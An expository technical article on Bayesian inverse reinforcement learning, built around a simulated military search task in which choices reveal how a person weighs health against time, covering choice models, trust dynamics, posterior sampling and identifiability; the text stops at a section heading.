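# Inferring how a person weighs health against time from their choices

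## Health, time and reward weights

People often accept a delay to lower their risk of harm, but they differ in how much delay they will accept. A program that advises them needs to estimate this trade-off for each person, since advice that suits a cautious person wastes the time of someone in a hurry. Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate it from a person's choices by inferring a reward function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for that person. The Bayesian version produces a probability distribution over the weights the person might put on health and time.

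The problem comes up wherever two aims conflict. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of an observer who could learn from recorded car trajectories how a typical driver balances safety and speed when approaching a merge at a freeway entry ramp. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* gives a medical example. Some patients in rehabilitation will accept more pain to recover quickly, while others prefer less pain and a slower recovery, and a robot that sets their exercises has to suit both.

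### The search task

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, study the exchange in a military search task. A soldier goes through a town building by building, looking for threats. Before each building a drone scans the inside and reports a probability *p* that a threat is there. The soldier can wait for an armoured robot, which takes time to deploy but prevents any injury. Or the soldier can enter at once, which takes no extra time but leads to an injury if there is a threat inside. A separate program, the advising agent, recommends one of the two actions, and the soldier is free to ignore it. (Bhat and colleagues mostly call this agent "the robot", which makes it easy to confuse with the armoured one.)

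The soldier in the simulation is a computer model. An injury counts as 10 units of health loss. Waiting counts as 10 units of time loss, whether or not a threat is inside.

The experiments with people use other values for lost health and time. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), students played the soldier in a video-game version, where each unprotected meeting with a threat took away 5 points of health and the armoured robot needed about 15 seconds to deploy. A mission had a 25-minute limit and 40 buildings, 23 of which held threats. A participant who waited for the robot at every building would spend about 10 minutes waiting, and one who never waited would lose 115 points of health. The experimenters told participants to limit the damage to the soldier and to finish as quickly as possible, but let them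 decide how to balance the two.

The reward function puts both losses on one scale:

reward = −*w* × (health loss) − (1 − *w*) × (time loss)

The health weight, *w*, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the health loss. The time weight, 1 − *w*, multiplies the time loss. Both losses are subtracted, so the highest possible reward is zero, which the soldier gets by entering an empty building without waiting. A person with *w* = 1 cares only about avoiding injury, and a person with *w* = 0 cares only about saving time. The formula leaves out anyone who enjoys delay or injury for its own sake, which seems a safe omission for this task.

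The advising agent has a reward function of the same form as the soldier's, but its weights may be different. Bhat and colleagues treat neither set of weights as the true one. A health weight describes how a particular person chooses, not whether they choose wisely. In the experiments, it describes how a student treats a simulated soldier's health points, which may differ from how the same student would treat a real injury.

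### When waiting is worth it

We assume the person always picks the action with the higher expected reward, meaning the reward averaged over the chance that a threat is inside. *H* is the health loss from an injury, and *C* is the time loss from waiting.

Waiting costs *C* for certain, so its expected reward is −(1 − *w*)*C*. Entering leads to an injury with probability *p*, so its expected reward is −*wpH*. Waiting is the better action when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

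(1 − *w*)*C* < *wpH*

Adding *wC* to both sides gives *C* < *w*(*C* + *pH*), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

wait if *w* > *C* / (*C* + *pH*)

With *H* = *C* = 10, as in the simulation, the threshold simplifies to 1 / (1 + *p*). At a building with *p* = 0.3 it is 0.77, so only a person who strongly favours health will wait. At *p* = 0.7 it falls to 0.59. Its minimum is 0.5, when a threat is certain, because the injury from not waiting is then as certain as the delay from waiting, and both count for 10 units.

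That lower limit agrees with a result from Bhat and colleagues' simulation. They gave one version of the advising agent a fixed health weight of 0.5, which weights health and time equally. This is quite reckless under these costs, because they found that entering was always better in expectation. The agent therefore kept recommending it, and simulated soldiers who cared more about health lost trust in the agent.

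The rule treats each building separately and assumes that *w* stays constant across buildings. But a searcher with very little mission time left may start to take more risks, according to the University of Michigan account. Bhat has said that he wants to drop the assumption of constant preferences in later work.

### Why the weights need a fixed scale

Only the ratio of the two weights affects which action is better. Suppose one person has a health weight of 0.75 and a time weight of 0.25, and another has weights of 3 and 1. The second person's expected rewards are four times the first's for both waiting and entering, so both people wait at exactly the same buildings. If neither makes errors, we could not tell them apart from any record of their choices. Ramachandran and Amir relied on the same general point in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), noting that multiplying all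 rewards by a constant leaves the best course of action unchanged.

Some convention therefore has to fix the scale, and such a convention is a normalisation. The one in the search task makes the two weights sum to 1. It has a practical advantage, because an observer who learns the health weight then has the time weight for free. With three aims in place of two, the observer would have to learn two numbers. (The freedom to rescale becomes less simple for a person who makes mistakes, because the size of the rewards then affects how often the mistakes happen.)

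The weight also depends on the units of the losses. In the experiments, the losses are 5 health points and 15 seconds. For a building with *p* = 0.7, the threshold weight is 15 / (15 + 3.5), or about 0.81, if time is measured in seconds. If time is measured in minutes, the delay is 0.25 and the threshold drops to about 0.07, even though the decision is the same. A health weight of 0.8 therefore means little without the units of health and time.

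### What the weight is not

The trade-off rate is the health weight divided by the time weight, *w* / (1 − *w*). It is the number of units of time loss that offset one unit of health loss, and is usually easier to interpret than the weight. A person with *w* = 0.8 has a rate of 4, and would accept up to 4 units of delay to avoid one unit of health loss. In the simulation, where the health and time losses are equal, the rule is to wait if the rate is greater than 1 / *p*.

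| Health weight | Trade-off rate | Waits when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | never waits |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.11 |

The rate rises faster at higher weights. Increasing the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the rate by 0.5, while increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the rate by 5. If the adviser needs the rate, an error of 0.1 in the weight therefore matters more when the weight is high.

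A weight is also different from a belief about danger. In the rule, *p* should be the probability that the soldier has in mind, which may differ from the drone's figure. Suppose two soldiers both wait at a building where the drone reports 0.3. One accepts the report and has a trade-off rate of 4. The other distrusts the drone, thinks the real probability is 0.6, and has a rate of 2. The rate times the probability is 1.2 for both, so both prefer to wait. An observer who assumes that everyone accepts the drone's figure will overestimate how much the second soldier cares about health. Disagreement about danger is built into the experiments, because the advising agent has prior information about the buildings that participants never see.

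Lastly, people can say what they prefer. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) asked participants before each mission to move a slider to show how important saving health was relative to saving time. The later experiments also collected this stated preference and used it to score the mission, multiplying the percentage of health remaining by the slider value and the percentage of time remaining by that value's complement. The agent estimated the weight from the participants' choices.

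There is no good reason to expect the two numbers to match, because the slider doesn't specify how much health is worth how much time. Somebody who leaves it in the middle probably means that both matter, but in the simulation, a person with a health weight of 0.5 would enter a building with a 95% chance of a gunman inside to avoid the wait.

### From choices back to weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. In his definition, which Ramachandran and Amir repeat, the observer must determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. In the search task, the behaviour is the sequence of waits and entries, the soldier senses the drone's reports, and the model of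 the environment consists of the two costs and the protection that the armoured robot gives.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng noted that a reward function can be hard to write down directly. In driving, for example, it can be hard to specify exactly how the different things a driver wants should trade off. They assumed that the relevant features are known and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so only the weights had to be found. The search task has the same structure, with health loss and time loss as its two features.

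A person's choices rarely determine a single weight. Suppose an error-free soldier waits at a building with *p* = 0.7 and enters one with *p* = 0.3. The first choice implies that *w* is above 0.59, and the second implies that it is below 0.77. Any weight in between explains both choices. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this ambiguity as a key difficulty and proposes heuristics that pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidate reward functions and gave each a probability.

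Their approach needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weight before the observer has seen any of the person's choices. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An observer with relevant data can use a better prior. For one of their experiments with students, Bhat and colleagues built a prior from the choices of earlier participants, and it gave more probability to weights that favour saving health.

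The posterior is the distribution over weights after the observer has taken the choices into account. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight by the probability that a person with that weight would have made the observed choices, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the goal as a posterior over reward functions, computed from demonstrations, a prior and a model of how the person's behaviour depends on the reward. That model has to allow for mistakes, because under the strict threshold rule no weight fits a soldier who waits at *p* = 0.3 and enters at *p* = 0.7.

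A point estimate is a single number used in place of a distribution, such as its mean, median or mode. Bhat and colleagues use the posterior mean as their estimate of a person's health weight. A plug-in calculation treats such an estimate as the true weight.

A plug-in calculation, which uses only the posterior mean, can give an overconfident prediction for the error-free soldier. With a uniform prior, the two choices above leave a posterior spread evenly between 0.59 and 0.77, with a mean of 0.68. Now the soldier reaches a building with *p* = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.67. The mean is just above the threshold, so the plug-in prediction is that the soldier will certainly wait. But only 57% of the posterior lies above the threshold, so an observer who used all of it would put the chance of waiting at 57%. The difference may not matter for a program that only has to recommend one action,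 but it probably does for one that has to predict what the soldier will do or decide whether to ask first.

The two remaining questions are how an observer can infer a distribution over the health weight from choices, some of them mistaken, and when one number, usually the mean, can replace that distribution without making the program's decisions worse.

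## How a person's choices update an estimate of the weight

An observer needs a choice model to learn the health weight from choices that include mistakes. The model gives the probability of each action for a person with given weights. Bhat and colleagues start with the logistic rule and add a second rule for how a person responds to advice.

### The logistic rule

Under the logistic rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(κ × its expected reward), where exp is the exponential function and κ is the rationality coefficient. For the two actions in the search task, this gives

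P(wait) = exp(κ*E*wait) / [exp(κ*E*wait) + exp(κ*E*enter)]

where *E*wait and *E*enter are the expected rewards of waiting and entering. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(κ*E*wait) shows that only the difference between the rewards matters:

P(wait) = 1 / [1 + exp(−κ(*E*wait − *E*enter))]

With the simulated costs, *E*wait is −10(1 − *w*) and *E*enter is −10*pw*, so waiting is better by 10(1 + *p*)*w* − 10. At a building with *p* = 0.7, this is 17*w* − 10. A person with a health weight of 0.7 gains 1.9 units by waiting and, with κ = 1, waits 87% of the time. A person at 0.9 gains 5.3 units and waits more than 99% of the time. Someone at 0.6 is just above the threshold of 0.59 and waits only 55% of the time. Mistakes are therefore common when the two actions are nearly equal in value, and become rarer as the difference grows.

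The rationality coefficient κ sets how sharp this pattern is. At κ = 0, the person has a 50% chance of waiting at every building, whatever their weights. As κ grows, the logistic rule approaches the strict threshold rule. For the person with a weight of 0.7, the chance of waiting at *p* = 0.7 is 55% if κ is 0.1, and practically 100% if κ is 10. The value of κ is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, because multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying κ by 10.

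Under this rule, each weight gives some probability, though a low one, to the soldier's waiting at *p* = 0.3 and entering at *p* = 0.7, a pair of choices that no weight could explain before. Of the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best fit is 0.7, which gives the pair a probability of about 4%. If the five weights start out equally likely, the posterior mean after the two choices is 0.63.

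Ramachandran and Amir chose the logistic rule because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to work with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a more principled argument. It considers a person who settles for actions that are good enough, with an average reward that falls short of the best by a fixed amount. Many patterns of behaviour would fit that description, and the logistic rule is the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the shortfall itself. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller κ. This argument makes the rule a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

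In the search task, the simulation sets κ to 1, but an observer could also treat κ as unknown. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) put a prior on both this coefficient and the reward function and inferred them together.

### Following advice

A soldier who waits after a recommendation to wait may care about health or may simply be doing what the agent suggested.

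Bhat and colleagues handle this with what they call the bounded rationality disuse model. "Bounded rationality" refers to the logistic rule, and "disuse" to people who stop relying on a machine they distrust. In this model, the person follows the recommendation with probability *t*, their current level of trust in the agent. Otherwise they ignore it and choose by the logistic rule. If *q* is the logistic probability of the recommended action, then

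P(accept) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

P(refuse) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)

A person may accept the agent's recommendation because they trust the agent, or they may ignore it and happen to pick the same action. They refuse only if they ignore the agent and pick the other action.

At *p* = 0.7, a soldier with *t* = 0.8 and a health weight of 0.5 would wait only 18% of the time without advice. When advised to wait, the soldier waits 84% of the time, and almost all of those waits come from trust.

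How a person acts after setting the advice aside strongly affects what an observer can infer. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a similar search with two models of this behavior. In its version of the disuse model, a person who ignores the advice puts on protective gear with a probability equal to the danger reported before the mission. In its reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Neither rule includes the person's weights, so an observer who assumed either one could watch a whole mission without learning anything about the health weight. In Bhat and colleagues' model, the logistic rule ties the choices to the weight.

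### One update, step by step

With advice and trust included, Bayes' rule becomes

P(*w* | choice) ∝ P(choice | *w*, advice, *t*) × P(*w*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior then serves as the prior at the next building.

Suppose the observer considers only the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and gives each a prior probability of 0.2, so the prior mean is 0.50. The drone reports *p* = 0.7 and the soldier, whose trust is 0.8, waits for the armoured robot. The table gives the posterior if the agent had recommended entering, which makes waiting a refusal, and if it had recommended waiting, which makes waiting an acceptance.

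| Health weight | Chance of waiting if left alone | Posterior after waiting against advice | Chance of waiting if advised to | Posterior after waiting on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | under 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.181 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.089 | 0.836 | 0.190 |
| 0.7 | 0.870 | 0.423 | 0.974 | 0.221 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.484 | 0.999 | 0.226 |
| Mean | | 0.78 | | 0.53 |

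Waiting against advice raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.78 and nearly rules out the two lowest weights. Waiting on advice raises it only to 0.53 and leaves all five weights plausible. Entering lowers the mean to 0.31 if the soldier acts against advice, but only to 0.48 if they follow it.

Five candidate weights are enough for this example, because a continuous uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives the same results, 0.78 and 0.53, to two decimal places.

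### Why refusals reveal more

A refusal has probability (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*) under each candidate weight. The factor (1 − *t*) is the same for all the weights, so it cancels when the observer rescales the results to sum to 1. This leaves 1 − *q*, the chance that the person would have picked this action with no adviser present. A refusal is therefore as informative as an unadvised choice, and the observer doesn't need to know how much the person trusts the agent. In the example, waiting against advice favours a weight of 0.9 over 0.1 by a factor of about 4,000.

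When the person accepts, trust (*t*) stays in the formula. The probability of acceptance, *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*, is between *t* and 1 whatever the weight, so one acceptance can favour one weight over another by a factor of at most 1/*t*, which is 1.25 when trust is 0.8. When trust is complete, the factor is 1 and acceptances provide no information about the weight.

An observer would need to see 15 acceptances in a row at buildings with *p* = 0.7, with trust staying at 0.8, to match the effect of the single refusal in the table. An acceptance raises the estimate more when the person is less trusting. One acceptance of advice to wait raises the mean to 0.58 if trust is 0.5, and to 0.67 if trust is 0.2. An observer who overestimates trust will therefore learn too little from acceptances, but refusals will still move the estimate by the right amount.

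The better an agent's recommendations fit a person, the fewer refusals it sees, and so the less it learns. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment with students, participants refused about 4 of the 40 recommendations per mission from an agent that adopted their estimated weights, and about 12 of 40 from agents that kept their own weights. The adaptive agent may not need more refusals, since there is little reason to change advice that a person keeps accepting. But its estimate can stay imprecise for a long time, which becomes a problem if the task changes.

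The factor (1 − *t*) cancels only if trust is the same for every candidate weight. Someone who cares about time might have lost trust after a series of recommendations to wait, while someone who cares about health would have gained it. A refusal would then also be evidence about the weight through what it shows about trust. Participants in the experiments report their trust on a slider after each building, so the agent can treat it as known.

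### How trust changes

Trust in this model is a number between 0 and 1 that moves with experience. The formula comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, who represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which here act as running scores of good and bad experiences. The mean of the distribution serves as the predicted trust:

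predicted trust = α / (α + β)

α goes up by a fixed amount each time the machine succeeds, and β goes up by another fixed amount each time it fails. Each person has their own two amounts and their own starting values for α and β, so there are four numbers to estimate per person.

In one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, each success adds 20 to one score and each failure adds 50 to the other. If both scores start at 50, trust is 0.50. A success raises it to 70/120, or 0.58, while a failure lowers it to 50/150, or 0.33, which is twice as large a change. Later experiences have less effect. Once both scores have reached 500, a success raises trust only from 0.50 to 0.51.

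Guo and Yang chose this form to fit three findings from earlier experiments: present trust depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust settles over repeated interactions with the same machine. The level it settles at depends on the machine's reliability. With the same amounts of 20 and 50, trust in a machine that succeeds 80% of the time settles at 16/(16 + 10), or 0.62.

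The model was tested on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and reported their trust after each one. Each participant's reports were predicted using a prior built from the other 38. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, clearly lower than that of the earlier methods used for comparison. The participants were also sorted into three types: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The last two names suggest that not everyone adjusts trust in the orderly way the formula describes.

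There may be no single right answer about whether to wait, so the agent needs a definition of success. Bhat and colleagues count a recommendation as a success if the recommended action gave the person at least as much reward as the other action would have, given what was actually in the building. Whether a recommendation succeeds therefore depends on the person's own weights. Suppose the agent recommends waiting and a threat turns out to be inside. For a person with a health weight of 0.7, waiting scores −3 and entering would have scored −7, so the advice succeeded. For a person with a weight of 0.3, the scores are reversed and the advice failed. The agent thus needs an estimate of the health weight to predict the person's trust, which it must also estimate to interpret their decisions to accept its advice.

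The definition also makes success depend on the outcome of the advice, which can be unfair to a cautious adviser. A person with a health weight of 0.9 does better on average by waiting at buildings with *p* = 0.3. But 70% of those buildings are empty, and at each empty one, the recommendation to wait counts as a failure. With amounts of 20 and 50, trust would settle at about 0.15, even though the agent always recommends what the person should want. Bhat and colleagues saw this in their simulation, where trust was generally very low when the agent and the simulated soldier were both extremely cautious, although their weights matched.

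Using a Beta distribution for trust doesn't make the health weight harder to update. Both formulas in the disuse model are linear in *t*, so if trust doesn't depend on the weight, averaging over its distribution gives the same result for a single choice as using its mean.

### From one weight to many

In the search task, an observer can update an estimate of the weight by listing candidate values, because the weight is the only unknown. Even a list of 1,000 values takes almost no computing time. But each additional unknown multiplies the number of combinations. With 100 candidate values each, two unknowns give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion.

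Many studies of inverse reinforcement learning use gridworlds, simple simulated mazes in which an agent moves from square to square. If each square can have its own reward, a 10-by-10 maze has 100 unknown values, as Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With only five possible values for each reward, there are about 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to list.

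One remedy is to have fewer unknowns. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as in the search task and in Abbeel and Ng's work, the observer only has to learn the features' weights, however many squares or buildings there are. This remedy fails if the features leave out something the person cares about.

Actions often have later consequences, and the logistic rule then uses an action's Q-value in place of its immediate expected reward. The Q-value is the total reward the person can expect if they take this action now and act as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the search task as simulated, entering one building doesn't affect what is in the next, so the future adds the same amount to both actions' Q-values and cancels when the two are compared. In a maze, one step can lead to treasure and another to a dead end, so the observer must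 solve a planning problem to find the Q-values. The solution depends on the reward function, so the observer must solve the problem again for each candidate reward function.

### Sampling reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir sampled reward functions from the posterior instead of listing them all, using a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. A Markov chain is a sequence of random moves in which each move depends only on the current position. They chose the rules for moving so that, in the long run, the chain spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

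Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function, with each value rounded to a multiple of a small step size, and solve the planning problem for it.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring reward functions at random as a proposal.
3. Check whether the current plan is still the best under the proposal. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the two reward functions are so similar.
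4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current reward function. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Repeat from step 2, then use the average of the visited reward functions as an estimate of the posterior mean.

The five weights from the earlier example show how step 4 works. Suppose the soldier has waited against advice and the chain is at 0.7. A proposal of 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.484/0.423, which is more than 1, so the chain moves. A proposal of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.089/0.423, so the chain moves only 21% of the time. Over many steps, the chain visits 0.7 and 0.9 often, 0.5 occasionally, and the two lowest weights hardly ever.

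Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the algorithm avoids computing the total over all reward functions, which is hard to compute and which Bayes' rule would otherwise require. However, the logistic rule also contains a sum over the available actions, which changes with the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's published formula treats this sum as part of the constant and leaves it out. In the search task, omitting it would score a wait by its own reward alone and ignore how bad entering would have been. The posterior mean after the refusal would then be 0.87 instead of 0.78. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the sum in its version of the rule.

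Mandyam and colleagues object more broadly that a choice model built on Q-values isn't guaranteed to produce valid updates, and that earlier Bayesian researchers never checked whether it does. The argument seems weaker when the probabilities of the actions sum to 1 for every reward function, as they do in the search task, because Bayes' rule then applies as usual. Their own method avoids Q-values in the choice model. It estimates the probability of a choice from a training set of agents with known reward functions, giving more influence to agents whose reward functions resemble the candidate. This method still requires planning to prepare the training set, unless one already exists. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many unknowns, so they too use weighted features.

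Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior and *N* states (squares, in a maze), the number of steps the chain needs grows only in proportion to *N*², multiplied by a term for the desired accuracy. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as *N* grows. They say this is no real restriction, since one can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the best plan. But under the logistic rule, shrinking the rewards while κ stays fixed makes every choice look more random, which flattens the posterior and makes it easier to sample. The result therefore gives less assurance that the chain will be fast for people who choose reliably.

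Their experiments don't depend on the proof. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the sampled posterior gave more accurate reward estimates and better plans than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. For a problem with 16 states, they could also compare the samples with the set of rewards that would have produced the observed behaviour, and the two looked very similar.

The prior affects the estimate more in problems like these than in the search task, because a few observations can't determine hundreds of values. Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors under which most states are likely to have rewards near zero. For a treasure-hunting game, they used a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards.

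Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also infer κ, but their chain proposes a new reward function and a new κ by drawing both from the prior, regardless of its current position. It then compares how well the old and new pairs explain the choices. The chain can jump across the whole space in one step, but once the data have narrowed the posterior, most draws from the prior explain the choices badly, so the chain seldom moves.

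### Newer samplers and approximations

Even with quick repairs, PolicyWalk has to keep solving planning problems as it moves. Newer methods avoid this by working backwards. It takes a lot of computation to get from rewards to Q-values, but little to get from Q-values to rewards:

reward of an action = its Q-value − γ × expected Q-value of the best next action

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A program that samples Q-values can use this formula to compute the corresponding reward function without planning.

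ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does this. Its steps are simple enough that the program can also compute the slope of the posterior, which points towards more probable values. It can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a kind of sampling that follows the slope and so can make longer moves than a sampler that picks a neighbouring point at random. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk in the paper's tests.

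*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used both samplers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PolicyWalk for a structured environment and ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward. The program started a new chain whenever new demonstrations came in. It discarded the first 100 steps, took between 200 and 1,000 more depending on the environment, and kept every other one of those because neighbouring samples tend to be alike.

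The main alternative to sampling is variational inference, in which the program picks a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the parameters until one of them fits the posterior. This is much faster than sampling, but the family may not include a distribution with the right shape, or the fitting procedure may make the distribution too narrow. The 2025 paper tried a variational method that Chan and van der Schaar had published in 2021, and found its estimates of uncertainty too unreliable for deciding which demonstrations to ask for next.

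*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL) gives a likely reason. Chan and van der Schaar's method keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Because rewards and Q-values constrain each other, fixing the Q-values removes uncertainty about the rewards. QVIRL instead fits a distribution over the Q-values. A neural network produces a mean and a spread for the Q-value of each action in each situation, along with how strongly the Q-values vary together, and the backwards formula turns these into a distribution over rewards. The fitting process favours distributions that make the observed choices probable and penalises those that stray far from the prior.

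The paper reports a test of this on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations from a simulated expert. The gridworlds are small enough that ValueWalk's posterior is a reliable reference. An accurate 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals did so 89% of the time, QVIRL's 90%, and those from Chan and van der Schaar's older method only 52%.

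QVIRL can also learn from the raw pixels of two Atari games, which are far too large for the samplers. There was no reference posterior for those games, so its good calibration in small mazes may not carry over to them. QVIRL trains its posterior only on the situations in its data, so it needs extra data from outside the demonstrations to estimate its uncertainty about unfamiliar situations.

This machinery is useful if the observer wants to learn many weights, or if each choice affects later ones, but it isn't necessary for estimating a single health weight.

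### Other kinds of choice

Behaviour other than waiting and entering can also reveal a person's weights. For example, the soldier could answer a question about two imaginary buildings, or stop the armoured robot on its way. Jeon and colleagues argue that an observer can treat all such behaviour as a reward-rational choice, which means that the person chooses from some set of options according to the logistic rule.

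For each kind of behaviour, we have to specify the options the person could have chosen and how each option maps to an outcome. The mapping is needed because a reward function scores outcomes, not words or button presses.

In a comparison, the person sees two courses of action and picks one, so the set of options is explicit and needs no translation. A demonstration is a choice from all the courses of action the person could have shown, even though nobody listed them. When a person physically corrects a robot, such as by pushing its arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and the translation gives the path the robot would follow after each. Switching a robot off is a choice between what it was about to do and having it stop where it is. Once the options and the translation are specified, the update is the same as before, and a single posterior can combine different kinds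 of evidence.

Suppose the advising agent could send the armoured robot by itself, and the soldier could call it off. At a building with *p* = 0.7, the soldier calls it off when half of the delay has passed. The soldier has already lost 5 units of time, so the choice is between losing 5 more and risking an injury. The threshold is 5/(5 + 7), or 0.42, so calling the robot off is evidence for a weight below 0.42. Entering at the start would only have been evidence for a weight below 0.59, so the late change is stronger evidence that this soldier dislikes waiting.

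In the disuse model, accepting the agent's recommendation is only partly a reward-rational choice, because a person who trusts the agent accepts without comparing rewards.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a set of options nobody has stated is risky, because the observer may get the set wrong. If the soldier in the example didn't know that the robot could be called off, letting it arrive would not be evidence about the health weight. But an observer who assumed the soldier knew would count it as evidence of caution.

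## What the choices cannot show

A weight is identifiable if enough data of the kind observed could determine it. More choices usually narrow the posterior, but they don't always make the weight identifiable, because people with different weights may choose identically in every building they encounter. Carelessness or a false belief about the danger can also produce the same choices as a different weight.

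### Weights the task cannot reach

In the simulation, an injury and a delay each count as a loss of 10 units, so the health weight needed to justify waiting is never below 0.5. Two people with health weights of 0.1 and 0.45 will both enter every building if they make no errors. The first would accept up to 0.11 units of delay to avoid one unit of health loss, and the second up to 0.82, but in this task avoiding one unit of expected health loss always takes at least one unit of delay.

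Suppose such a person enters a building where a threat is certain. With a uniform prior, the posterior is then uniform from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and later entries don't change it. The observer has learned only that the weight is below 0.5. The mean is 0.25 because the prior was uniform over that range.

People who make mistakes reveal a little more, because someone at 0.3 waits by accident slightly more often than someone at 0.1. But with κ = 1, the observer would need about 320 entries in a row at *p* = 0.7 to favour 0.1 over 0.3 by a factor of ten. The result would also depend on the logistic rule accurately predicting mistakes that happen less than 1% of the time.

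Changing the penalties is far more effective. If the penalty for waiting is 2 units instead of 10, the threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 10*p*), which is 0.22 at *p* = 0.7. Three entries in a row at that threat level are then enough to favour a weight of 0.1 over 0.3 by a factor of ten. Even then, the threshold cannot fall below 0.17, its value when a threat is certain.

At the other extreme, if the drone never reports a probability below 0.1, everyone with a weight above 0.91 waits every time, so the observer would need a longer delay to tell them apart. A delay cost of 50 would raise the threshold at *p* = 0.1 to 0.98.

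This makes no difference to an adviser who only works with the original trade-off, because the right advice is the same for everyone below 0.5. If the delay changes, for example because a faster robot arrives, the right advice may no longer be the same for all of them.

### Carelessness and the weight

Suppose a soldier waits at 87% of the buildings where the drone reports 0.7. If κ is 1, the soldier's health weight is 0.70. But a soldier who chooses more carefully and has a lower health weight would wait just as often, as would one who chooses less carefully and has a higher weight.

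| Health weight | κ | Waits at *p* = 0.7 | Waits at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 2 | 87% | 4% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 87% | 29% |
| 0.81 | 0.5 | 87% | 57% |

No number of choices at *p* = 0.7 can separate these three people, but they behave very differently at *p* = 0.3. The reason is easiest to see in the log-odds of waiting, which is the natural logarithm of P(wait) / P(enter). Under the logistic rule, the log-odds equal κ times the difference between the two expected rewards:

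log-odds = κ[10(1 + *p*)*w* − 10] = 10κ(*w* − 1) + 10κ*w* × *p*

As a function of *p*, this is a straight line with intercept 10κ(*w* − 1) and slope 10κ*w*. Choices at one threat level give one point, and many lines pass through it. Choices at two levels fix the line. The slope minus the intercept is 10κ, so

κ = (slope − intercept) / 10

*w* = slope / (slope − intercept)

For the person in the middle row, the log-odds are 1.9 at *p* = 0.7 and −0.9 at *p* = 0.3. The slope is 2.8 / 0.4 = 7 and the intercept is −3, which gives κ = 1 and *w* = 0.7.

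The observer only has estimates of the two frequencies. With 20 unadvised choices at each threat level, the standard error is about 0.03 for the weight and 0.3 for κ, so the weight is much easier to learn than κ. A third threat level helps check the choice model. Any two points lie on a line, but if the third is clearly off it, something in the model is wrong.

We can separate κ from the weights only because the weights sum to 1. Otherwise, a larger κ would affect the choices in the same way as larger weights. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) explains this for a similar choice rule.

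### Why uncertain buildings reveal more

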